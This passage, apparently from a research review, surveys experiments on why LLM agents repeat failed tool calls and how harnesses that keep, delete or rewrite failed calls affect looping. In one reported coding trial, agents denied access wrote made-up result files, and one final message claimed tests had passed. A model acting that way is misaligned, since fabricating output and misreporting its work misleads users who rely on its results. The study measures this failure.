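Some results differ greatly from the averages. GPT-4o-mini did best with the full history in the household and the shop. Its household score was 62.0 with the full history, 52.5 with the window and 54.5 with clearing. In the maze, it scored 62.0 with the full history and 82.0 with the window. A likely reason is that an agent searching a house has to remember which cupboards it has opened, while each maze observation includes the current position and the goal. On a web research benchmark, where agents also need their earlier findings, they scored 29.3% with clearing down to six rounds and 23.4 to 25.0% with windows of various sizes.

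Another maze experiment tested how the history's content affects the agent. The researchers started every run from the same position but planted either an efficient four-move history (left, left, up, up) or a back-and-forth one (right, left, right, left). After the back-and-forth history, agents with a six-round window scored 3.1 over the next 60 steps, while those with periodic clearing scored 32.8. The planted moves drop out of a six-round window almost at once, so their influence probably lasted because the agent imitated them and then imitated the moves that resulted. The two histories also revealed different cells of the maze, so they differed in information as well as style. And because a maze allows only four moves, researchers can't use it to distinguish copying an action from imitating a pattern of actions.

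### Why diagonal attention may not cause the imitation

Wan and colleagues say they have not shown that diagonal attention causes the drop in performance. The causation could run the other way. An agent's responses usually share a format, such as a thought followed by an action. If the model repeats an action for some unrelated reason, perhaps because the observation hasn't changed, its new tokens line up with those of the earlier response. Heads that match similar tokens will then produce a diagonal whether or not they influence the choice of action.

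A large attention weight also shows only where a head reads from. Mahaut and Franzon found heads that counteract repetition, and such a head may well attend to the repeated text to suppress it. It would then add to the diagonal while making a repeat less likely. Averaging over all heads combines these heads with those that promote repetition.

Qwen3-8B has more diagonal attention than Llama-3.1-8B, and it also repeats its last action more often, in 22% of maze steps against 17% and in 28% of steps in a crafting game against 6%. This doesn't settle whether diagonal attention causes the repetition, because these are only two models, they differ in many other ways, and moving left twice in a maze is often correct. Wan and colleagues also used preference training to reduce diagonal attention, and average scores mostly rose, but such training changes much else in a model. A more convincing test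 would leave the history in place, set the diagonal weights to zero in chosen heads, and count how often the agent still repeats itself.

### A general rise in the error rate

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, wanted to separate the effect of a history's length from that of its content, so they used a task that requires almost no thought. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned an integer to each of 100 common words. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add that word's value to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with constructed ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest step so that an old mistake would not count again at every later turn. An answer was correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, even when that total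 was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 100 even when the history contained no errors, so that drop must come from length. Accuracy fell further when the history contained errors, so the content of the history also lowers accuracy. They call this second effect self-conditioning. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

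Larger models handled long histories much better. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct) had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 after an error-free history. Planted errors still lowered their accuracy, which is a reason not to expect size alone to solve the problem, even though the copying effect was weaker in the larger of Gumaan's small models.

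Accuracy also declines without planted errors. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were free of mistakes. If accuracy per step were a constant $p$, the chance of 15 correct steps would be $p^{15}$, which equals one half when $p$ is about 0.955. Accuracy must therefore have dropped well below its starting value within a few turns.

Reasoning before answering made a large difference. With thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to answer correctly rather than to continue the text in the most likely way. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which left less for the model to imitate. The results are consistent with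 either explanation.

Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Gemma3 models still made more mistakes after a history with errors, even when the planted history included worked reasoning. When the earlier turns contained no reasoning, the models also stopped writing theirs out, although they had been told to. They copied the form of their earlier answers rather than any particular answer, which is a clear case of imitating a style.

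Reasoning models can still get stuck. An agent whose search has failed must think of something else to try, whereas a running total has one obvious next step. In the Schlesinger example, Gemini-3-Flash reasoned before each search but sent the same query twice.

Sinha and colleagues also tried a sliding window on Gemma3-12B. The fewer recent turns they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. A short window suits this task unusually well because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. A tool-using agent with a short window may lose the record of which calls have already failed.

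For evidence from realistic tasks, the researchers read failed agent runs that another group had annotated. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on the household benchmark ALFWorld. They counted overly long plans and misjudged progress as well as repeated actions, and they admit that it is often a matter of opinion which step in such a run was wrong.

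A wrong entry in the history can also spread without any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a list of records and number each one. Shortly after step 100, Serval changed the number in one of the model's answers to 10 more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each new number was one higher than the last, so every later step would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring.

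When Serval instead put a reminder of the true count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. Gumaan's instruction not to repeat failed calls had no such effect. The models and tasks differ, but it may also matter that the reminder supplied the right value, which the instruction did not.

A model can also start making errors when it has no earlier error to imitate. In another test, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every step, and the model lost count in all 20 runs with the text and in none without it. An agent may therefore lose track of its task because of bulky tool output rather than its own past mistakes. Experiments that only lengthen or shorten the history can't distinguish these causes, which is a good reason to plant errors while holding the length fixed.

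### Copying a planted answer

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether models repeat a specific wrong answer already in the conversation, either as a suggestion from the user or as the model's own answer in earlier turns. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 spatial mathematics problems and, for each model, 50 coding problems that it had failed on its first try.

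Averaged over both versions, accuracy fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In the version with the model's own earlier answers, which is closer to an agent's history, it fell by 37% in mathematics and 36% in coding. The coding result applies to problems that the models already found hard, so it may not carry over to coding in general.

In these tests, the user asked the same question again and nothing in the conversation indicated that the earlier answer was wrong, whereas a stuck agent normally has an error message in its history. The results are therefore comparable to Gumaan's copying effect, not to the corrective gain.

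A separate multiple-choice test shows how much of the damage comes from exact copying. Nam and colleagues picked a wrong option at random and put it in the history as the model's earlier answer. The table gives the share of the model's subsequent wrong answers that matched the planted option. The questions come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and each has three wrong options, so about 33% of wrong answers would match if the model chose evenly among them.

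| Model | 2 planted copies | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 65% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 90% | 99% |

Most of the mistakes were copies, and more planted copies led to more copying in every model. There was no clear trend with model size between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Because the researchers chose the options at random, the models were often repeating answers they would not have given otherwise, much like the broken calls in Gumaan's first study.

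Proprietary models also copy text when the copied answer isn't wrong. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 95 open-ended questions from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an average of 49.4 different answers per question, but only 7.9 when the history already contained five copies of one of its answers. The number fell from 42.4 to 17.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 48.5 to 45.6 for GPT-4.1. Larger models can therefore also copy whole answers word for word, though the amount of copying varies widely between models that people use for similar work.

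Nam and colleagues conclude that being good at a problem gives a model little protection against a planted error, though this holds for some models more than others. With two planted copies, the correlation between a model's original accuracy on a problem and its accuracy afterwards was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The latter two still tended to do best on the problems they had originally solved reliably.

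### Errors carried from one run to the next

Some harnesses store material from finished runs and give it to the agent in later tasks. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) examine how this can preserve mistakes. They distinguish raw records of past runs from the rules, summaries and skills that a model infers from those records. If the model infers a faulty rule and the agent follows it in a later task, the record of that task will contain actions based on the rule. The model may then infer the same rule again from its records, even if the harness has deleted the original rule. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

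Agents practiced for ten rounds in each of nine settings, one for each pairing of three models with three benchmarks. The table gives the average success rate on tasks not used in practice.

| What the agent can use | Average success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 41% |
| Raw records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Stored rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Raw records, with temporary guidance discarded after each task | 59.9% |

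Despite the paper's title, agents did better on average with every kind of memory than with none, and raw records helped in all nine settings. A record of the agent's own past actions is therefore not harmful in itself. But these records come from other tasks and include successful runs, so they differ from the history of a run that is going wrong.

The problem came from keeping the inferred rules. In a more direct comparison, the agent used freshly written guidance in both versions, but the harness discarded it afterwards in one and stored it for later tasks in the other. Storing it lowered success in all four settings tested. With Llama-4-Scout in the simulated household, success fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, while with Qwen3-Coder-Next it fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

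The evidence that errors reproduce in the way Wang and colleagues describe is weaker. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it had a success rate at least 5 percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if a flagged rule had been present in the runs they came from, and in one setting the difference was 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce this pattern by themselves, since they tend to call up the same rules and to end in failure, so the researchers treat the result as descriptive.

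An agent given deliberately wrong skills succeeded on 20% of 30 app-based tasks, compared with 23% with no skills and 40% with correct ones. The gap between wrong skills and no skills is about one task. None of these experiments measured repeated calls, so they are more relevant to the error rate and imitation than to loops.

### Noisier observations with fewer loops

If a history of consistent failures keeps an agent in a loop, making the history less consistent might help it escape. Zenkri and Brock (2026) found something like this in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, using a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts, each with two positions. Hidden locks determine which parts can move at a given moment, and the agent has 20 moves to release a target part.

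OpenAI's o1 first solved the puzzle through a robot arm, with ten trials for each of three kinds of input: camera images, images with depth information, and an exact description of every part's position. Its final success rate was 80% with all three. With plain images, it needed 11 moves and misread the result of a move about 22% of the time, compared with 15 moves and 5% with the exact description. With so few trials these differences could be chance, but they led the researchers to suspect that the misreadings were helping.

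They tested this with GPT-4o in a simulation without images. After each move, the program reported the opposite of the true outcome with a set probability. Success rose from 23.3% with accurate reports to about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, then fell as the share of false reports increased further. With 30 trials at each probability, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

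Zenkri and Brock link the improvement to fewer loops, which they define as sequences of at least three moves that occur more than once in a trial. Loops were about 26% less common at the best noise level than with accurate reports. Conditions with more loops tended to have lower success (correlation −0.69).

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because successful trials end early and so have less room for a repeated sequence. By a rough calculation, an agent choosing among the four parts at random would repeat a sequence of three moves in about three-quarters of 20-move trials, but in less than a fifth of ten-move trials. Anything that helped the agent succeed sooner would therefore appear to reduce loops. Comparing only the first ten moves of every trial that lasted that long would reduce this problem, but it would leave out the fastest successes.

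The noise could also have worked in more than one way. It makes the history less repetitive, which might weaken imitation. A false report can also lead the agent to believe that a blocked part has moved, which gives it an ordinary reason to try a different part next. Or the noise may make the agent's choices more random, which is quite a good strategy in a puzzle with only 16 arrangements and no penalty for a wrong move. Varying the wording of accurate reports would help separate these explanations, since it would make the history less repetitive without misleading the agent. For most real tools, false results would do more harm than a loop, for example if an agent was wrongly told that a payment had gone through.

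## Experiments that keep, delete or rewrite the failed call

After a failure, a harness can keep the failed call in the history, delete it, or replace it. One argument for deleting the call is that seeing it makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. The argument for keeping it is that the model has no other evidence that something went wrong. Both arguments are partly right, but in the two experiments where researchers deleted the failed call without replacing it, the model repeated that call more often than under any other treatment.

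### The case for clearing and the case for keeping

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Zhanfu Yang (2026) recommends clearing the context before every retry. Otherwise, the agent's wrong outputs and faulty reasoning stay in the context when it tries again. Yang cites a developer blog about an agent that kept returning to a faulty service address because the address appeared in its earlier attempts. The experiments with planted errors support the general idea. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after a history containing mistakes, and Cheng and colleagues found that new attempts shared the structure of the failed attempts in the context.

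*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), an essay on lessons from building the general-purpose agent Manus, argues for keeping failed calls in the context: "Erasing failure removes evidence. And without evidence, the model can't adapt." A model that sees a failed action and the resulting error should become less likely to try similar actions.

Ji also has a financial reason to leave the history alone. Model providers charge less for the part of a prompt that hasn't changed, because they can reuse their earlier computation. When Ji was writing, a million input tokens for Claude Sonnet cost $0.30 if the provider could reuse them and $3 if it couldn't. Manus reads about 100 tokens for every token it writes, so the price of input matters a lot. If Manus deletes an earlier entry, the provider has to process everything after that point again at full price.

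The essay contains no measurements of whether keeping failures improves behaviour. It also includes a warning that supports the other side. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats similar actions because its history is full of them. Ji recommends slightly varying the wording and format of the entries. So Ji accepts that agents imitate their history, and disagrees with Yang mainly about the remedy.

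Yang and Ji are also discussing different amounts of text, since Yang wants to clear whole failed attempts at a task and Ji wants to keep individual wrong turns within a run that is still going.

### A model with two error rates

Yang describes an attempt as a chain of $T$ tool calls that must all succeed. In the first attempt, each call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$. After any failed attempt the context is contaminated, and each call in later attempts fails with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$. The chances that a whole attempt succeeds are therefore

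$$p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T \quad \text{and} \quad p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T.$$

An agent fails $K$ times in a row if it fails the first attempt and then all $K-1$ contaminated ones, so its chance of succeeding within $K$ attempts is

$$P_K = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

If the harness clears the context each time, every attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$, and the chance becomes $1-(1-p_0)^K$.

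Yang proves that clearing always gives the higher chance. The printed proof reverses an inequality, but the result is correct. It follows from the assumption that $\varepsilon_1$ is larger than $\varepsilon_0$. This assumption excludes the case Ji expects, in which an agent learns something useful from its failure and $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$. The model also ends an attempt at the first failed call, so it can't describe an agent that recovers from an error or repeats one call many times within a run.

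The evidence that real agents behave this way comes from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, and an agent solves one if its changes pass the project's tests. Verdent's coding agent had a pass@1 of 76.1%, which is the share of issues it solved on its first try, and a pass@3 of 81.2%, the share it solved at least once in three tries. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent would solve $1-0.239^3$, or 98.6%, within three.

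Yang attributes the gap of 17.4 percentage points to contamination. Solving the formula for $p_1$ gives a success rate of 11.3% for each attempt after the first. With eight calls per attempt, the error rate per call rises about sevenfold, from 3.4% to 23.9%. Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001. This close fit is not evidence for the model, because $p_1$ is a free parameter chosen to match a single number, and a different $p_1$ could match any other pass@3 between 76.1% and 98.6%.

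### Unequal tasks produce the same gap

Verdent's attempts may not have shared a history. Verdent allowed "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue", which Yang takes to mean attempts in the same context, but nothing in the report shows that the agent could see its earlier attempts. The 76.1% figure suggests separate runs. It is probably an average over several runs of the benchmark, because 76.1% of 500 issues is 380.5, which isn't a whole number. Verdent may have used the same runs to count the issues that the agent solved at least once.

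Tasks of unequal difficulty would produce the gap even without contamination. In the invented set of tasks below, every attempt is independent.

| Tasks | Share of all tasks | Chance of success per attempt | Solved on first attempt | Solved within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.3% | 100% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Uncertain | 13.6% | 50% | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Too hard | 17.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | | 76.1% | 81.2% |

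These are exactly Verdent's two figures. The agent is no worse on its second attempt at a given task, but most of the tasks it has left are too hard for it. On the second attempt, it solves only 14% of the 23.9% of tasks that it failed at first, which is close to the 11.3% that Yang attributes to contamination. In general, if each attempt at task $i$ succeeds with probability $q_i$, and the average of $q_i$ over tasks is $\bar q$, then the average of $1-(1-q_i)^k$ is at most $1-(1-\bar q)^k$. For more than one attempt, the two are equal only if all tasks are equally hard.

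Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten separate times on each SWE-bench Verified issue, so nothing could carry over from one attempt to another. With a minimal harness, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of issues per attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% in all five. If the issues had been equally hard, independent attempts would have solved 99.4% at least once in five attempts and 10% in all five. The results are what one would expect if the model finds many issues easy and many others nearly impossible.

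Fitting Yang's formula to these runs gives a success rate that drops from 63.5% to 10.1% after the first failure. That result would indicate severe contamination, but the attempts had no shared context that could be contaminated. Yang reports gaps of 35 and 37 points for two other agents whose attempts started fresh, and attributes them to differences in task difficulty. Such differences can also explain Verdent's smaller gap, so the SWE-bench figures don't show that contamination occurs.

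### Restarting a whole attempt

A better test would retry tasks that an agent has already failed, with and without the failed attempt in the context. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to this in *AgentRewind*, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They built 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had not met. A run ended if the agent failed the same requirement in five consecutive submissions.

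Agents that continued with their full history stopped improving earliest. Agents that started over with the original files and notes from their earlier attempts eventually solved more tasks than those that continued, although their gains in partial progress were inconsistent. The most successful agents could go back to any earlier step they chose. When they did, the harness restored the history and files from that step and added a summary of the abandoned work.

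This at least partly supports clearing a long failed attempt. But restoring the files can itself help if the agent has deleted something important or broken a configuration, so the gain may not come from the shorter history. Every agent that went back also received notes or a summary, so Zhuang and colleagues did not test the bare restart that Yang recommends.

### Deleting one failed call in a small model

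*Feedback That Backfires* includes trials in which an agent makes its own mistakes and has several chances to recover. Gumaan gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, 24 tasks in the simulated office, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The trials compared six harnesses that handled failures differently.

In the table, the repeat rate is the share of failed calls that exactly match an earlier failed call in the same run. A run ends in a loop if it reaches the six-step limit and contains a repeated call. The decoder ban stops the model from writing the same token sequence as an earlier failed call.

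| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Repeat rate | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and error | 10 of 24 | 31% | 29% |
| Keeps both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 14 of 24 | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 8 of 24 | 16% | 8% |
| Deletes the call and error | 8 of 24 | 80% | 67% |
| Keeps both and bans the failed call | 10 of 24 | 8% | 12% |
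| Uses the description and the ban | 8 of 24 | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed call led to by far the most repetition. Deletion restores the exact prompt that produced the call, and with greedy decoding the model then writes the same call again. If the agent completes one step and then fails, it makes the same failed call in each of its other five steps. Four of those five failures are repeats, which gives a rate of 80%. Of the 24 runs, 8 solved the task and 16 ended in a loop, so with this harness the agent seems to have either solved a task or looped until the end.

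The increase from 31% to 80% is clear even with so few tasks, and so is the decrease to 8% with the ban. The evidence for the description's effect is weaker. In a comparison on the same tasks, the description lowered the repeat rate by 14 points, with an interval from a 32-point decrease to a 2-point increase.

Less repetition did not lead to more solved tasks. The ban left the number of solved tasks unchanged, and the description was associated with two fewer. (Gumaan later writes that the description raised success, but the reported results show the opposite.) One reason is that 18% of the model's actions were prose where the harness expected a call, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, and changing the record of failed calls doesn't fix this. The instruction not to repeat calls had no clear effect on repetition, yet it was the only change that raised success, by 17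 points (interval 4 to 33). Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this.

In one task, the ban stopped exact repeats but left the agent just as stuck. The agent converted 88 kilometres to miles and tried to write the result to a file, but put `str(54.6806)` where the tool expected a plain value. With the standard history, it made the same faulty call five times. With the ban, it kept the faulty value and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument.

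### Deleting a completed call in a larger model

In their work on DeLoop, Chen and colleagues tested how the record of a completed call affects repetition in Qwen3-8B, a model 16 times as large. They took 300 partial histories from CodeGym, a benchmark of coding problems that an agent solves through tool calls. In each history, they either kept or deleted the most recent completed call and its result, then sampled the model's next action eight times. When the history still contained the record, the model repeated the call in only 3.3% of samples. After deletion, it did so in 48.8%.

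These calls had succeeded, so the agent already had the information it needed. The test therefore shows that models use records to avoid redundant work, but it is weaker evidence of how they respond to errors. The 48.8% also shows that the model tended to make these calls, unlike the broken calls in Gumaan's probability measurements.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the exact text of the record matters. They used 150 points at which the agent had looped and kept all versions of the history at about the same length.

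| Record of the earlier call | Samples that repeat it |
|---|---|
| Original call and result | 15.3% |
| One line stating the call and its result | 17.6% |
| The same statement inside a summary | 16.5% |
| Only the returned value, without stating that the agent made the call | 18.9% |
| No record | 43.3% |

All four kinds of record reduced repetition by a similar amount, so the benefit came mainly from the information and not its original wording. A harness can therefore shorten the record of a completed call without losing much of that benefit. But the model doesn't always use the record. When the harness regularly summarised older steps, about a quarter of runs still repeated a call that appeared verbatim in the context.

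### Changing how the model receives an error

Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. They delivered the same error to each model in five forms of the conversation. The tools in their scenarios only looked up information, such as flight times or parcel locations. Each error was transient, fixable by changing an argument, or impossible for the agent to fix.

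| Form | Failed call and error | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | kept | nothing |
| Guidance in the result | kept | a sentence of guidance after the error |
| Replacement note | deleted | a note, usually at the end of the user's request |
| Added turn | kept | the same note in a new user message |
| Replacement turn | deleted | the same note in a new user message |

The note names the tool, its arguments and the error, and ends with a sentence of guidance. After a transient error, the guidance is that the same call should work on a retry. After an error the model can't fix, the guidance is to inform the user. These forms therefore test how well a model follows correct advice, not whether it can diagnose the error itself. Because the note restates the arguments, deleting the original call doesn't remove its content, whereas Gumaan's descriptions did.

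An initial study with eight models also included the note without any guidance. The table shows how often each model acted correctly in 60 conversations, by repeating the call after a transient error or stopping after an error it couldn't fix.

| Model | Transient, unchanged | Transient, note without guidance | Unfixable, unchanged | Unfixable, note without guidance | Unfixable, note with guidance |
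|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

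With the unchanged history, seven of the eight models were reluctant to repeat a call even when repeating was right, which makes their perfect scores for stopping less impressive. Qwen3-8B stopped after every unfixable error, but it also never retried after a transient one and corrected only 2% of fixable calls. It seems to have had a general tendency to give up. Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite, calling the tool again after almost any error.

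Replacing the failed exchange with a note made models much more willing to call the tool again. Calling again was correct after a transient error, but the replacement also made Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B keep trying in many cases where they should have stopped. Adding the guidance fixed this for both models.

### The Llama models that stopped stopping

Guidance did not help Llama-3.1-8B. With the replacement note, it kept calling the same tool until the five-turn limit in 55 of 60 conversations about unfixable errors. Even with the sentence "Do not call any tool again," it stopped in none of 60. Changing the structure of the conversation worked better. After one failed call, a new user message made it stop in 59 of 60 cases. Without that message, it stopped in 41 cases when the history contained two failed calls and in 58 when it contained three.

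A record of repeated failures helped this model end the loop, but in Gumaan's small models further failures made the repeated call more likely. Deleting the record after each failure would prevent the failures from accumulating.

The larger study showed that deleting the failed exchange can also make a model that already behaves well do worse. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unfixable errors with the unchanged history, 2% with the replacement note and 100% with the added turn. Llama-3.1-8B needed both the record of its failed call and the new user message to stop. It stopped in 98% of cases with the added turn but in none with the replacement turn, which has the same message without the failed exchange.

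Most other models performed about equally well with the added turn and the replacement note. Across all errors, the added turn beat the replacement note by 3.9 percentage points in the seven smaller models and 5.3 in the six larger ones. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, these differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with the added turn.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 places in real coding sessions, where the history contains more useful detail. Qwen3.6-27B chose a correct action in 57.8% of cases with the added turn and 45.6% with the deletion. The difference was smaller for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at 55.6% against 51.1%, and could easily be due to chance. The Qwen3.6-27B result is also uncertain, because the errors come from only six sessions and a stricter scoring rule reduces the difference from 12.2 to 6.7 percentage points. Both versions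 told the model what to do, and the added turn beat the unchanged history by 34.4 percentage points in both models, so on these histories the guidance mattered more than whether the failed call was kept or deleted.

The same study gives some evidence on Ji's argument about cost. For the action right after an error in a real session, the computer reprocessed a median of 1,081 prompt tokens with the added turn and 965 with the deletion. Keeping the history therefore saved nothing at that step. It may save money on later steps, which the study did not measure.

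### A coding agent without access

Woo and colleagues then built the added turn into the software that runs the model, with rules for detecting and classifying errors, and tried it in a coding agent. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it with tests. In one condition, the service refused every request and replied that it required an access token. The correct response was to report this to the user, because any result file would have to contain made-up data.

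| | With the added turn | Qwen3-8B without it | Qwen3-32B without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs reporting the access problem | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Average requests to the service | 1 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Runs writing a made-up result file | 0% | 33% | 50% |

Each model had only six tasks, but the difference is large. The reporting figures without the added turn may be too high, because the researchers detected reports by keywords. They read the seven final messages that counted as reports and found that one claimed the tests had passed, one only listed possible causes, and two described the error but left a made-up file in place.

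Both conditions kept the failed call, so this trial is evidence for giving clear guidance in an added message, but it doesn't show whether keeping or deleting the call works better. The benefit also depended on the error and the model. When the service failed only twice before recovering, Qwen3-32B passed the tests in all its runs with the added message and in half without it, but Qwen3-8B passed in 33% with it and 50% without it.

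On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, the added turn raised the pass rate after transient errors from 2.7% to 28.3% in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A model must retry the failed tool to pass these tasks, so the gain again reflects how rarely these models retry without advice. The added turn had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark that scores the final state after a longer series of turns.

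### Why deletion helps in some cases and hurts in others

If a harness only deletes the failed call, a greedy agent should repeat it forever unless something else changes. An agent that samples may choose differently, but the call keeps its original probability, which averaged 48.8% across the 300 histories from CodeGym. If the harness deleted each repeat and sampled again, the model would make the same call three more times in a row in at least about 12% of cases ($0.488^3 \approx 0.12$), and more often if the probability varies between histories.

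Real systems are less predictable than Gumaan's, even with greedy decoding. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs soon diverged because of small numerical differences in the software that runs the model. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens and then issued different search commands, and only one of them solved the task. Clearing the context may lead to a different attempt by chance, but a developer can't rely on it.

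Whether an agent should repeat a failed call depends on the kind of error. Most of the errors in Gumaan's trials came from faulty calls, so the 80% repeat rate was wasteful. After a dropped connection, the same harness would have retried immediately, which is often correct. For the same reason, Woo and colleagues' note without guidance helped after transient errors but sometimes did harm after unfixable ones.

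Model size affects how much harm the copied text does. *Feedback That Backfires* concludes from trials in the small model that the context must change after a failure, and that the change must not consist of adding the failed call itself. The first requirement is consistent with all of these results. The second is less convincing for larger models. Most of them did equally well with or without the failed call once they had guidance, and the Llama models needed it in context to stop repeating themselves. This agrees with the positive corrective gain that Woo and colleagues measured at these sizes. Even Gumaan's half-billion-parameter model repeated itself far less with the failed call in context than with no record at all.

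The length of the failed attempt also matters. A single failed call takes up little space and may be worth keeping, but a long attempt can contain a wrong plan and dozens of similar actions for the model to imitate. Wan and colleagues found that clearing most of a long history often improved scores, and in *AgentRewind* agents did better after going back with a summary than after continuing. Replacing a failed attempt with a short account of what failed can preserve the evidence Ji wants to keep and remove most of the text Yang worries about. For whole attempts, none of these studies compared such an account with a completely empty context while leaving the files unchanged.

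## How often agents get stuck in benchmark runs

Reported rates of repetition in benchmark runs range from almost zero to 96.5%, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers counted. Runs with repeated calls fail more often than runs without them, but the repetition may not cause the failures, since a hard task can make an agent both repeat itself and fail.

Chen and colleagues note that the benchmark AgentBench (2023) had already found that repetition was the main reason agents reached their task limits.

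### Observed rates

Chen and colleagues ran their models on 300 CodeGym tasks with a limit of 30 rounds. Otani and colleagues used about 3,000 questions from five question-answering benchmarks. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, gave models specialised tools and 259 problems from physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences, and looked at what each model did immediately after a failed call.

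| Study | Model and set-up | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, full history | at least one earlier call repeated with the same result | runs | 29.0% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | the same | runs | 21.3% |
| | Qwen3-8B, full history | each such repeat | actions | 6.6% |
| Otani and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash, planning one step at a time | at least one exact repeat, whatever the result | tasks | 5.5% to 45.5% |
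| | GPT-4.1-mini, planning one step at a time | the same | tasks | 0.4% to 2.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | a range of models | the next call is identical and fails again | failed calls | 64.3% |

These rates can't be meaningfully ranked against each other because their counting rules and denominators differ. Otani and colleagues count a successful retry, but the other two groups do not. The denominators matter even more. The 29.0% and the 6.6% for Qwen3-8B describe the same behaviour in the same set-up, first as a share of runs and then as a share of actions.

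The share of runs that contain a repeated action also depends on how long the runs are. If every step had an independent 3% chance of being a repeat, 14% of five-step runs, 31% of 12-step runs and 60% of 30-step runs would contain at least one. The same agent would therefore look much less prone to loops on short tasks than on long ones.

How often an agent loops also depends on the task and the quality of its tools. Using each environment's own repeat detector, Chen and colleagues found loops in 55.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs in the household benchmark ALFWorld and in 96.5% of its runs in ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments. Gemini-3-Flash's highest rate, 45.5%, was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. With the weakened search tool from the Schlesinger example, that rate rose to 66.9%.

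So the table doesn't show that Gemini-3-Flash is more prone to loops than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparisons within one study are safer. On the same HotpotQA questions, with the same tools and the same rule, GPT-4.1-mini repeated a call in 0.6% of tasks and Gemini-3-Flash did so in 45.5%. That is a real difference between the models, at least for this kind of task.

### Repeats straight after an error

The figure from Shen and colleagues looks alarming, but it needs careful reading. They define loop escape as

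$$1 - P(\text{the next call is identical and fails} \mid \text{a call has failed}),$$

and report a value of 35.7% from an analysis of 6,617 errors. In the other 64.3% of cases, the model made the same call again and it failed again.

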